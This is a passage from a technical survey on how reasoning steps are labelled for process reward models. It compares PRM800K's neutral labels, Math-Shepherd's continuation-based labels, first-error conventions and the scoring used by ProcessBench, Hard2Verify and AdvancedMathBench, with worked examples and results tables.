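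In their printed example, the problem is to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. In step 5 the model divides 4 by 2.5 to find Briana's speed and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6, which puts her in third place. It ranks the runners with the wrong figure in step 6, then checks the result in steps 7 and 8 without noticing the error. It finds the error in step 9 and gives the right answer in steps 10 and 11. Steps 5 to 8 are therefore wrong, and the other seven are correct.

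The example also shows how step size affects the labels. Step 6 gives correct speeds for three other runners before the false ranking, but the whole step counts as wrong. Step 9 repeats the false equation only to reject it, so the step counts as correct.

OpenAI's o1 applied these rules to produce the training labels. Human annotators who reviewed a sample accepted 96.3% of its judgements, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The annotators could see each model's verdict and explanation while they decided, which may have made them more likely to agree.

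The PRM trained on all 1.7 million labels identified correct steps with an F1 score of 82.8, against 76.8 for the best rival. But the test labels followed the same rules as its training labels, while the rival PRMs were trained on labels made in other ways. A fairer test is how well a PRM chooses correct answers. Yang, He and colleagues trained one PRM on all the labels from a set of solutions and another on only the labels up to the first error in each solution. Choosing among 64 attempts at each MATH problem, the PRM with all the labels picked a correct answer for 79.2% of problems and the other PRM for 78.0%. When the other PRM was given extra solutions to match the number of labels, it also reached 79.2%. On AIME 2024, the PRM with all the labels stayed ahead, but by only two problems out of 30.

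So labels after the first error are useful mainly because they provide more training data per solution. Except perhaps on the hardest problems, the experiment doesn't show that a PRM learns anything from them that it couldn't learn from more solutions labeled only up to the first error.

Yang, Bai and colleagues look for a single step in a failed trace, the first "critical error". This is a factual error or logical fallacy that disrupts the current line of reasoning and from which the model does not recover. They prompt the judge to check that no later step corrects or disputes the error.

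One of their examples concerns an infinite sequence of whole numbers that never settles into a repeating pattern. The problem is to find the smallest number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms it can contain, which is 2,026. In step 14 the model wrongly claims that a finite number of blocks would force the sequence to repeat. It never goes back to this claim, and more than a hundred steps later it accepts infinity as the answer.

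The test is meant to find a step worth replacing. Yang, Bai and colleagues took 334 problems that a small Qwen model had failed in all 128 attempts. When the model continued from the erroneous step, 0.07% of new attempts succeeded. They had the same model write a replacement for that step with a reference solution in view. When it continued from the replacement, 1.56% of attempts succeeded, and the number of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 29 to 80.

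The replacements clearly helped, but this is weak evidence that the test had found the decisive mistake. Deleting the erroneous step and letting the model try again from just before it left the success rate at 0.07%, no better than starting from scratch. The model may have made the same mistake again. In an earlier experiment with a different small model and other problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro located the errors, and restarting just before them raised the success rate from 0.97% to 2.37% without a replacement step. A better judge may explain the difference, but so could the different model and problems.

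The two rules also differ in when a grader can apply them. Under *Beyond the First Error*, the label of any step but the last depends only on the text up to that point, which is all the text available to a PRM while a model is still writing. The verdict under *InT* depends on what the model writes later, so that rule suits analyzing finished traces.

### One short trace under four rules

The table shows an invented trace for the problem of counting the whole numbers from 1 to 50 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The trace contains one error, in step 3, and one correction, in step 5.

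| Step | Content | All wrong after first error | Stop at first error | *Beyond the First Error* | *InT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 of the numbers are multiples of 2 | correct | correct | correct | – |
| 2 | 10 of them are multiples of 5 | correct | correct | correct | – |
| 3 | So 25 + 10 = 35 are divisible by 2 or 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | error, not critical |
| 4 | That leaves 50 − 35 = 15 | wrong | none | wrong | – |
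| 5 | Wait, I counted 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 twice, so it's 35 − 5 = 30 | wrong | none | correct | – |
| 6 | The answer is 50 − 30 = 20 | wrong | none | correct | – |

The first rule counts four of the six steps as wrong, and the second counts one of the three labelled steps. *Beyond the First Error* counts two of the six. Under *InT* there is no critical error, because step 5 withdraws the false total. In practice, Yang, Bai and colleagues wouldn't examine this trace, since its answer is right. With DeltaBench's tags, the result would depend on how the trace was divided into sections. If steps 1 to 4 formed one section and steps 5 and 6 another, the first would contain an error and the second a correct reflection.

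Small changes to the trace expose gaps in the rules. If the trace ended at step 4 with the answer 15, step 3 would become a critical error under *InT*, even though its wording is the same. *Beyond the First Error* would label steps 1 to 4 as before.

Now suppose the model drops its first method without comment. A new step 5 states that the numbers to be counted end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and step 6 counts four of these in each group of ten, which again makes 20. *Beyond the First Error* still labels both steps correct, since they follow a new approach without errors. The wording of *InT* is less helpful, because the model has recovered in the sense that it reaches the right answer, but no step corrects or disputes the 35. In a failed trace with several attempts, a judge who reads the prompt literally could choose an error in an abandoned attempt as the critical one, when a different error in the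 final attempt caused the failure.

A model can also express doubt about a mistake and then repeat it. *Beyond the First Error* includes a trace about a triangle *ABC* whose corner *C* lies on a 120° arc between *A* and *B*. The model gives the angle at *C* as 60°, writes "Wait, no", and then settles on 60° again, but the angle is actually 120°. Under *InT*'s wording, a later passage has disputed the error, but the model hasn't recovered from it. A grader should therefore count an error as recovered from only if the model replaces the false claim or stops relying on it.

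Guesses need their own rule. If step 3 were "Maybe it's 35?", a labeller could reasonably say that it isn't a claim. A workable test is whether the model goes on to use the guess. Step 4 subtracts 35 from 50, so the guess would count as an error. It wouldn't count if the model had rejected 35 straight away.

Finally, steps 3 to 5 might form a single paragraph. The error, its consequence and the correction would then share one label, and a labeller could justify marking the paragraph correct or incorrect. This will happen often when steps are around 500 tokens long.

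A dataset builder does not have to choose one of these rules during annotation. For each wrong step, the annotator can record what is wrong, whether the step introduces the error or only relies on an earlier one, and which later step, if any, withdraws it or moves to a new approach. A program can then compute every column of the table from these annotations.

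## Choosing the labels: positive, neutral and negative

If a grader can label each step of a solution only "correct" or "incorrect", no label fits a step that is true but useless, and it is unclear whether an unexplained or pointless step counts as incorrect. PRM800K has a third label, neutral, which its creators described in two different ways.

### Two accounts of "neutral"

In the main text of their paper, Lightman and colleagues call a step positive if it is correct and reasonable, and negative if it is incorrect or unreasonable. A neutral label "indicates ambiguity". A labeller might choose it for a step that is subtly misleading, or for a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Anyone who uses the data can decide later whether to count neutral steps as positive or negative.

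The appendix on labelling instructions defines the labels differently. There, a step is neutral if it is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. It is positive if it also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative.

The two accounts can give the same step different labels. A sentence that restates the problem is positive by the first account because it is correct, reasonable and unambiguous, but neutral by the second because it makes no progress. A subtly misleading step is neutral by the first account but could be negative by the second, if the labeller thinks that a misleading step isn't reasonable.

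The full instructions for the project's second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, mostly follow the appendix and call the labels "Great", "Okay" and "Bad". An Okay step is true and sensible but repeats something, offers encouragement or stalls. For example, a solver looking for the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ might work out 2¹, 2², 2³ and so on. The first few powers are Great because they reveal a pattern. Somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰ the labeller should switch to Okay, even though the steps are still true, because by then the solver should have noticed that the last digits repeat.

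The instructions also include an ambiguous example, in which a solver rewrites *x*² + *x* = 0 as *x*(*x* + 1) = 0 and adds that if *x* is not 0, we can divide by *x*. A labeller may mark this Great, because nothing in it is false, or Okay, because it creates some confusion about the case *x* = 0. A neutral label in the published data can therefore mean either "no progress" or "slightly misleading".

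The line between positive and neutral is also loose. Under the instructions, either label is acceptable for a step that writes out the definition of *n*!, as step 4 of the greatest-common-factor solution does. Step 2 of that solution, which proposes factoring both numbers, was labelled neutral, although the instructions count setting a direction in a step's favour. OpenAI told labellers that they didn't have to be fully systematic about such cases. Its quality checks tested only whether labellers marked the right steps as incorrect, so they didn't measure how consistently labellers separated positive from neutral.

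### What "negative" includes

A step in PRM800K can get a negative label without being false. Under the instructions, a labeller should be able to verify a step in about 30 seconds, or longer if they are rusty in that area of mathematics. If checking it takes pencil and paper, the step is Bad because the solver didn't explain it well enough. Off-topic text, obvious dead ends, going in circles, and relying on a picture that isn't there are also Bad. So is an incomplete final answer, such as *x* = −1 for the equation above, which also has the solution 0.

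A step can be Great even if it turns out not to lead to a solution, as long as a smart person might try the approach and it isn't obviously hopeless. OpenAI wanted models to learn how to recover from failed attempts.

The share of negative steps in PRM800K therefore depends on how tersely a model writes and how much mathematics the labeller remembers, as well as on how many statements are false. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a step is erroneous if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. A valid step that takes five minutes to check passes under this definition but fails under OpenAI's. If labellers give a reason with each negative label, a dataset can support both definitions.

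### How neutral labels worked in practice

In the first phase, which produced about 40,000 labels, labellers built solutions step by step. They rated several candidate steps, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or from a neutral one if none were positive. Lightman and colleagues found that solutions often got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress". In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions before labellers rated them.

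The PRM trained on these labels predicts a probability for each of the three. Before it can score a step, someone has to decide whether to count the neutral probability as positive or negative. This decision hardly matters for choosing solutions. Lightman and colleagues tried both options in the comparison of products and minimums described earlier, which used 1,860 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. Counting neutral as negative instead of positive lost four correct answers with the product (78.2% to 77.4%) and gained one with the minimum (77.6% to 77.8%).

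Whether neutral counts as positive matters much more for an error rate than for choosing between solutions. To be chosen, a solution only has to score higher than other attempts at the same problem, and these tend to contain similar neutral steps. Suppose the PRM gives a restatement of the problem a 20% chance of being positive, 78% of being neutral and 2% of being negative. The step's score is 0.98 if neutral counts as positive and 0.20 if it doesn't. If every attempt contains three such steps, switching from the first rule to the second multiplies every attempt's product of step scores by (0.20/0.98)³, or about 0.0085, and the ranking stays the same. Even if the switch leads to a different attempt being chosen, the result changes only if one of the two attempts has a right answer and the other a wrong one.

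An error rate is absolute, so every step reclassified as right or wrong changes it. Suppose two solutions have ten steps each. Solution A has seven positive steps and three neutral ones, while solution B has six positive, three neutral and one negative. A has fewer wrong steps than B whether neutral steps count as correct or wrong, but counting them as wrong raises A's error rate from 0% to 30% and B's from 10% to 40%.

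| Treatment of neutral steps | Step error rate | Solution error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Left out | 1 of 14 (7%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Counted as wrong | 7 of 20 (35%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

The position of the first error can change as well. In the greatest-common-factor solution it is step 3, but it would be step 1 if neutral steps counted as wrong. That would be hard to defend, since the labelling instructions require a neutral step to be correct. (ReasonEval, a method for grading reasoning, uses neutral labels as a sign of redundancy instead.)

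### Two labels, three labels or a score

Many projects skip the neutral label. In the annotation software Potato, annotators by default click the first incorrect step, and the program marks all earlier steps correct, though a neutral option is available (Potato, *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*). *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports little difference between training a PRM on two classes and on three, and uses two. This is reasonable for training, but without a neutral label, researchers can't tell from the data how much of a solution was padding.

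If a dataset stores the neutral label as 0, it needs a different value for steps that nobody has judged. The greatest-common-factor solution has two neutral steps and thirteen unlabelled ones. If a program filled the blanks with zeros, the solution would appear to have fifteen neutral steps.

Graded scores preserve more information about doubtful steps, but calculating an error rate requires a cutoff. When Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones, they counted a step as incorrect if the PRM gave it more than a 20% probability of being negative. They call this threshold arbitrary, and set it low because the PRM slightly favoured positive labels. This rule labels a step with a 30% probability of being negative as incorrect, while a 50% cutoff would label it correct.

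A score also needs a definition. A score of 0.7 could mean a 70% chance that the step is correct, or a 70% chance that a solver who continues from it will get the right answer.

### Correct, useful, or likely to succeed

A label can mean that a step is correct, that it makes progress, or that a solver continuing from it will probably reach the right answer. The table applies these three meanings to five possible steps in the greatest-common-factor problem, whose answer is 40,000. The last column is a guess about how a fairly weak solver would do.

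| Possible step | Correct? | Progress? | Likely to reach 40,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I need the largest integer that divides both" | yes | no | as likely as before |
| 200,000 = 2⁶·5⁵ | yes | yes | more likely |
| 20! = 2,432,902,008,176,640,000 | yes | little | less likely |
| 200,000 = 2⁹·5⁴ | no | no | only if the solver notices |
| 200,000 = 2⁶·5⁴ | no | no | very likely |

The last row is false, since 2⁶·5⁴ is only 40,000. But 20! contains four factors of 5, so the missing fifth one makes no difference, and a solver who does everything else correctly will get the right answer without noticing the mistake. The value of 20! in the third row is correct, but it leaves the solver working with a nineteen-digit number.

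Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the name PRM for a model that judges the current step, and call one that predicts future success a value model. The distinction affects how to combine scores. Multiplying the scores makes sense if each is the chance that one step is correct. But a prediction of success made at step 5 already takes steps 1 to 4 into account, so multiplying such predictions counts the same risks repeatedly. This helps explain why the last step's score works better than the product for PRMs trained on automatic labels, as Zhang and colleagues also found.

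### How sampled continuations produce a label

*Math-Shepherd* defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which is the third claim. To label step 3 of a solution, a program gives a model the problem and steps 1 to 3, has it finish the solution *N* times, and compares the final answers with the known one. If *K* are right, the soft label is *K*/*N*. The hard label is 1 if at least one is right, and 0 otherwise. No person or model judges the step itself. Wang, Li and colleagues used eight continuations per step from a 7-billion-parameter model, and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

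A false step can pass because the continuations repair it or because the mistake doesn't affect the answer, as with 2⁶·5⁴. A true step can fail because the continuations make a mistake later. If the model writing the continuations can't solve the problem at all, every step gets a 0, even in a perfect solution. Switching to a weaker model for the continuations would therefore raise the error rate computed from these labels, even for the same solutions.

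More continuations don't solve this problem. Let *q* be the chance that one continuation succeeds. The hard label is then 1 with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If each continuation has a probability *q* = 0.10 of reaching the correct answer, the chance that at least one does is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. These figures apply both to a false step that the model repairs one time in ten and to a true step in a problem that it solves one time in ten. Extra continuations therefore pass more true steps but also more false ones.

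Soft labels have a different weakness, which is sampling noise. With *q* = 0.5 and eight continuations, 29% of labels are at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a PRM trained to match *K*/*N* exactly may learn this noise, and recommends treating the label as a count of successes instead. This estimates *q* better, but *q* is still not the probability that the step is correct.

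### How well these labels match human judgement

Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand and found that the hard labels matched 86% of their own when each step had four continuations. Agreement fell with more continuations, which they attribute to false steps being labelled correct. The sample is small, the problems are easy, and the continuations came from a 70-billion-parameter model, not the smaller one that labelled the dataset. The labels were also noticeably worse when the model hadn't seen the questions in training.

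Agreement is much lower on harder problems. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with human ones on part of PRM800K's test data. Across seven Qwen models, the labels matched 61.0% to 66.5% of the time. Size didn't help, as a 32-billion-parameter model reached 63.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one trained for mathematics reached 66.5%. In PRM800K as a whole, 73.1% of steps are correct, so labelling every step correct might match the human labels more often, unless the proportion of correct steps is very different in the test data.

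Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions rather than noise. If a human marks a true step negative because it is badly explained, but continuations from that step succeed, the human label and the continuation-based label are each correct under their own definition.

Xie and colleagues also show how the errors carry over to a PRM trained on such labels. In one solution, a model factoring 10,101 treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The PRM gave this step 88.9 out of 100. In another, a model correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23, but the PRM gave the step only 40.3. The second case is less clear because the printed working ends in 1 where it should end in 2. If that slip was in the model's text, a strict grader could mark the step down too.

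Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from different sources. They tested the PRMs on finding the earliest error in *ProcessBench* solutions and on choosing one of eight attempts at problems from seven collections.

| Source of labels | Training samples | F1 on *ProcessBench* | Right answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (Zhang and colleagues) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
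| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because they use the same solutions. The human labels also did best at finding errors with the least data, but they are for different solutions. Ranking by the last column would give almost the opposite order, but the differences there are small, and taking the most common answer scored 66.2%, higher than any of these PRMs.

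Two results fit the explanation that continuation labels track success instead of correctness. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of *ProcessBench*, the PRM in the second row accepted only 54.4% of error-free solutions, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 95.4%. This gap would be expected if correct steps on hard problems often got a 0. *ProcessBench* also has 521 solutions with a right answer and a flawed step. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels located the error in about 19 of these, and the one trained on PRM800K in about 174.

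### Attempts to repair continuation labels

Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the continuations and a model judge agreed on where the error was, which removed about 60% of the data. The resulting PRM was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. So the continuations helped select a smaller training set, but there is little sign that they made the judge's labels more accurate.

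In a larger experiment with the same filter, hard labels clearly beat soft ones, but on unfiltered data the difference was small. Zhang and colleagues explain this by arguing that a step is either correct or incorrect, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step blurs the distinction.

The best cutoff for a hard label is less certain. With eight continuations, Zhang and colleagues got the best results by counting a step as correct if at least one succeeded, and results worsened as they raised the cutoff. But *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which covers problems with images, reports that positive steps with very few successes harm training. They behave like wrong steps mislabeled as correct, often because a continuation later corrected itself. The two findings are compatible because a higher cutoff labels all these doubtful steps negative, including the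 correct ones. Leaving them out of the data would avoid mislabeling either kind.

Xie and colleagues target self-correction directly. A judge model checks each successful continuation for a later step that explicitly revises the one under examination. If it finds one, the continuation counts as a failure. Agreement with human labels rose to between 66.7% and 71.0%, depending on the models, and the F1 score of a PRM trained on the new labels rose from 30.4 to 44.3. Using the PRM to revise labels that its predictions strongly contradicted raised the F1 score to 57.4. However, the judge can't catch a mistake like 2⁶·5⁴, because no later step needs to correct it.

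Jia and colleagues discard *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels and train a PRM on final answers alone. They treat a solution as wrong if any of its steps is wrong. When they scored each solution by its worst step, the PRM learned to give meaningful scores only at the end, where the answer appears. They then used an average weighted toward the more suspicious steps, and the resulting PRMs outperformed other methods that rely on final answers. But the training still treats every solution with a right answer as free of errors, and *ProcessBench* found flaws in about half of such solutions in its hardest set.

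## Stopping at the first error or labelling every step

A grader who knows what each label means still has to decide how far into a solution to keep labelling. Labellers stopped at the first negative step for most of PRM800K, and *ProcessBench* records only where the first wrong step is. This first-error convention reduces a solution's labels to the position of its first wrong step, or to a note that it has none.

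### The task and its score

*ProcessBench* numbers a solution's steps from 0 to *n* − 1. A checker, meaning any model that grades the solution, must return the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct.

One test case asks for the angle between 0° and 180° that has the same cosine as 568°. In step 1 the solver correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°. In step 2 it applies the rule cos *θ* = cos(180° − *θ*), which is missing a minus sign, and gets cos(−28°). Step 3 correctly states that cos(−28°) = cos 28°, and step 4 gives the answer as 28° instead of 152°. The label is 2, the first step with an error. A checker that returns 4 gets no credit, even though the statement in step 4 is false.

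Zheng and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for flawed and error-free solutions. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions for which the checker returns the exact index, and *c* the share of error-free solutions for which it returns −1. The score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*).

Suppose a checker grades nine solutions, four of them flawed.

| Solution | Earliest wrong step | Checker's answer | Result |
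|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | right |
| B | 1 | 1 | right |
| C | 0 | 3 | wrong place |
| D | 4 | −1 | missed the error |
| E, F, G, H | −1 | −1 | right |
| I | −1 | 2 | false alarm |

Here *a* is 2/4 and *c* is 4/5, so F1 is 0.8/1.3, or 61.5%. If the checker only had to detect whether each solution contained an error, its answer for C would count as correct, which would raise *a* to 3/4 and F1 to 77.4%.

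The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on error-free solutions and its accuracy at locating errors, so it is low if either accuracy is low. On the grade-school problems in *ProcessBench*, a small Qwen mathematics model accepted every error-free solution but located only 15.5% of the errors. The plain average of 100% and 15.5% is 57.8%, but the F1 score is 26.8%.

A single score still can't show which mistakes a checker makes. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, call a miss like D "under-critical" and a false alarm like I "over-critical", and count wrongly located errors separately. They made a checker stricter or more lenient by adjusting its internal activity while it wrote its assessment. Stricter checkers tended to find more errors but also to reject more error-free solutions, so two checkers with the same F1 score may need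 opposite corrections.

The name "F1" also covers several formulas. The usual F1 score in machine learning uses precision, the share of flagged items that are faulty, while this one uses accuracy on error-free solutions. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), the score for one of several benchmarks is the plain average of two F1 scores. Scores from different benchmarks may therefore not be comparable, even if both are called F1.

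### Why stop there

Lightman and colleagues supervised their PRM only up to the first mistake, partly to make it easier to compare step labels with labels for whole solutions. For a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information, namely that every step is right. For a wrong one, both show that a mistake exists, and step labels also show where it is. Labelling steps after the first mistake would have given step labels a further advantage and made the comparison harder to interpret.

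The other reason to stop at the first error is that labelling the remaining steps takes extra time. Without an answer key, a person can only establish that a solution is wrong by finding a mistake in it, and by then they have already done the work that a first-error label requires. For *Hard2Verify*, annotators labelled every step of Olympiad-level solutions. An average solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, and the longest took up to four hours.

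Neither reason implies that steps after the first error are uninformative. The need for a fair comparison applied to one experiment, so a dataset builder who isn't running that experiment can ignore it.

Zheng and colleagues have a more general objection to later labels. Suppose a step calculates *x* = 2 when *x* should be 3, and the following steps apply valid algebra to the 2. Each is sound as a piece of algebra but has a wrong value in it, so it is debatable whether to call it correct. A first-error label avoids the question. (The next section covers the rules that graders use when they do label such steps.)

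The convention also makes it easy to test different kinds of checker on the same data. A general language model can return the index of the first wrong step directly, while for a PRM, a program picks the first step that scores below a cutoff.

### What a first-error label leaves out

First-error labels don't record later errors. If the greatest-common-factor solution in the first section had also miscounted the factors of 3 in step 10, its labels in PRM800K would be the same. Someone using these labels to count a model's mistakes would find at most one per solution.

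Stopping at the first error also leaves correct later steps unlabelled, so researchers who need a label for every step have to assume the missing ones. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) tests a PRM on *ProcessBench* by treating every step after the first error as incorrect, as Uesato and colleagues did. The paper acknowledges that this may not match how real reasoning develops. In the cosine example, the rule would mark step 3 wrong, although cos(−28°) equals cos 28°.

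Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, build the same assumption into training data. A model wrote each proof step in both ordinary language and Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Every step from the first failed check onwards counts as incorrect. They tested their checker on PRMBench, a benchmark in which a language model has inserted errors into correct solutions. PRMBench's standard score treats only the erroneous steps as wrong, so it would have penalised every checker for following the instructions in *LeanPRM*. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore scored only the position of the first error.

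A label that ends at the first error also can't show a repair. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, raise this objection. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step *t*: the chance *α* that it breaks reasoning that was valid so far, and the chance *β* that it repairs reasoning that was not. If *p* is the probability that the reasoning is currently valid, then

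*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ₋₁(1 − *α*ₜ) + (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁)*β*ₜ.

Suppose *p* has fallen to 0.2 after a doubtful step, and the next step has a 70% chance of repairing the damage (*β* = 0.7) and no chance of adding any. Then *p* rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. If *β* is always 0, *p* cannot rise, and it equals the product of the chances that each step does no damage. Lightman and colleagues score solutions with this product, which amounts to assuming that no model ever recovers from a mistake.

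Gan and colleagues report average improvements over a Qwen PRM of 5.6% when their PRM guides a step-by-step search for solutions and 2.1% when it guides training. But their human step labels come from PRM800K, where labelling stops before any repair could appear, so their PRM has to learn about repairs mainly from data on whether solutions end correctly. This additional data may account for part of the gain.

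Omissions fit the convention badly too, because a missing case has no step of its own. The instructions for *Hard2Verify* tell annotators to mark the last step wrong if the overall proof leaves out a case. If an intermediate result leaves one out, they mark the step that states the result. Without such a rule, one annotator might choose the step where the proof divides into cases and another the conclusion, having noticed the same gap. (A later section looks at how often annotators disagree about the first error.)

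### When the first error is a minor one

The position of the first error depends on how small a defect the grader counts as an error. *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity, while the instructions for *Hard2Verify* tell annotators to record every error, "no matter how minor". A step with a small gap could therefore be the first error under *Hard2Verify*'s instructions but pass under *ProcessBench*'s. Disagreement about such a step may change just one of many labels when a grader labels every step, but it changes the solution's only label under the first-error convention.

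Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, published in July 2026, reject first-error labels for this reason. They argue that model-written proofs often contain minor slips before the flaw that actually defeats them. Their experts go through 888 proofs of university-level results and distinguish two kinds of error:

- A **fatal error** invalidates the overall argument, for example by proving only one direction of an equivalence.
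- A **recoverable error** is a local fault that a small correction would fix, such as a notation slip or a missing detail.

The experts record the first fatal error and every recoverable error before it, rather than stopping at the first error of any kind. They don't have to label anything after the fatal error, so this scheme also misses later independent mistakes.

In one of the proofs, the solver tries to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. In step 5 the solver mixes up two conventions for the direction of a curve's normal, which can flip the sign of the curvature. This doesn't affect the argument, which only needs the curvature to be constant. In step 9 the solver concludes that the circle is the shortest, having shown only that any shortest curve would have to be a circle. That doesn't follow without a proof that a shortest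 curve exists. A strict first-error grader would return step 5 and a lenient one step 9. The experts labelled step 5 recoverable and step 9 fatal, so a reader can get either answer from their annotations.

Deciding whether an error is fatal takes more judgement than finding a false statement, because the grader has to understand what the rest of the proof needs. Kong and colleagues send uncertain cases to further discussion. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses one component to search for possible errors and another to check whether each one is real and invalidates the solution. The idea is that a specific proposed error is easier to check than a whole solution.

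The published scores in *AdvancedMathBench* use the distinction between fatal and recoverable errors less than the annotations do. The scoring instructions treat a proof as correct only if the experts found no error of either kind. A checker that accepts a proof with only a recoverable error therefore gets zero for it, as it would for accepting one with a fatal error. When a checker rejects a flawed proof, another model compares the checker's explanation with the experts'. It gives full marks for finding the first fatal error and all recoverable errors before it, three quarters for finding the fatal error but missing some of the recoverable ones, and half if the checker misses the fatal error.

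Models sometimes reach a correct verdict with a poor explanation. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, scored 76.0 when only the verdict counted and 64.9 when the explanation counted too. It also rejected 95 valid proofs. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating conventional omissions or harmless notation choices as errors. Claude Opus 4.8 was too lenient, accepting 96.4% of valid proofs but rejecting only 37.9% of invalid ones.

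### Three tasks on the same solutions

*Hard2Verify* shows how much a checker's apparent skill depends on the task. Its 200 solutions have a human label on every step, so the same labels can be used to test a checker on three tasks: labelling each step, accepting or rejecting the whole solution, and locating the first error. The score for each task is a harmonic mean of two accuracies, like the one above. For step labels, these are the checker's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps.

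| Checker | Every step | Whole solution | First error, asked directly | First error, from step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 78.7 | 81.9 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| o4-mini | 68.1 | 81.7 | 57.6 | 53.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |

GPT-5 leads on every task, but the ranking of the other models depends on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro is second at labelling steps and judging whole solutions, but sixth of the 29 checkers tested when asked directly for the first error.

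Part of GPT-5's drop from 89.5 to 69.7 comes from the prompt. A program derives the whole-solution verdicts from the step labels, rejecting a solution if the checker marked any step wrong. The 69.7 comes from a different prompt that asks only for the index of the first error. Taking the first error from the step labels instead raises the score to 75.7, so about six of the twenty points are due to the prompt and the other fourteen to the task. Labelling every step may make a checker examine each one more closely, but o4-mini did worse with this method.

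The fourteen points can be traced to individual solutions. The published percentages imply that 158 of the 200 solutions are flawed and that GPT-5's step labels led to the rejection of 148 of them. The first step it marked wrong matched the annotators' choice in only 107 of those 148. In the other 41, it gave the right verdict but placed the first error at the wrong step.

Locating the first error is a stricter test than labelling every step. Suppose a nine-step solution has a mistake in step 3 that makes all the later steps wrong. A checker that marks only steps 4 to 9 as wrong labels eight of the nine steps correctly. It also correctly judges the whole solution to be wrong, but it scores zero for locating the first error.

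Random guessing also scores lower when the task is to find the first error. A checker that answers −1 half the time and otherwise picks one of nine steps at random would find only about 6% of first errors and score about 10, not the 50 that *Hard2Verify* gives for random guessing on all three tasks. Scores in the 40s on this task are therefore well above chance.

Some checkers fall below even that level. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench* but 2.5 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*, where it accepted 41 of the 42 error-free solutions but located the error in only two of the 158 flawed ones.

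### Results from 2026

In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four newer models on both benchmarks, asking them to label every step and give an overall verdict. For *Hard2Verify*, they report results only for the whole-solution task, using balanced accuracy, the plain average of the two accuracies. The table also includes two small checkers they trained from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

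| Checker | *ProcessBench*, first error (F1) | *Hard2Verify*, whole solution (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Small checker trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 |
| Small checker trained on *LeanPRM* | 74.9 | 72.8 |

None of the newer models beats the 87.9 that o1-mini scored on *ProcessBench* in 2024. They are unlikely to be worse at mathematics, and the prompts were different. The three Claude models also score within half a point of each other, which suggests that they have reached a limit set by the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels may be wrong, particularly on the hardest problems, and a checker that requires stricter justification will sometimes stop at an earlier step than the annotators did.

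*ProcessBench* also barely separates these models from the small checker trained on PRM800K, which scores about 20 points lower than they do on *Hard2Verify*. The two small checkers rank in opposite order on the two benchmarks. They started from the same model and had the same number of training updates, so their training data must explain most of the difference. A first-error score on *ProcessBench* therefore poorly predicts how well a checker will judge harder proofs.

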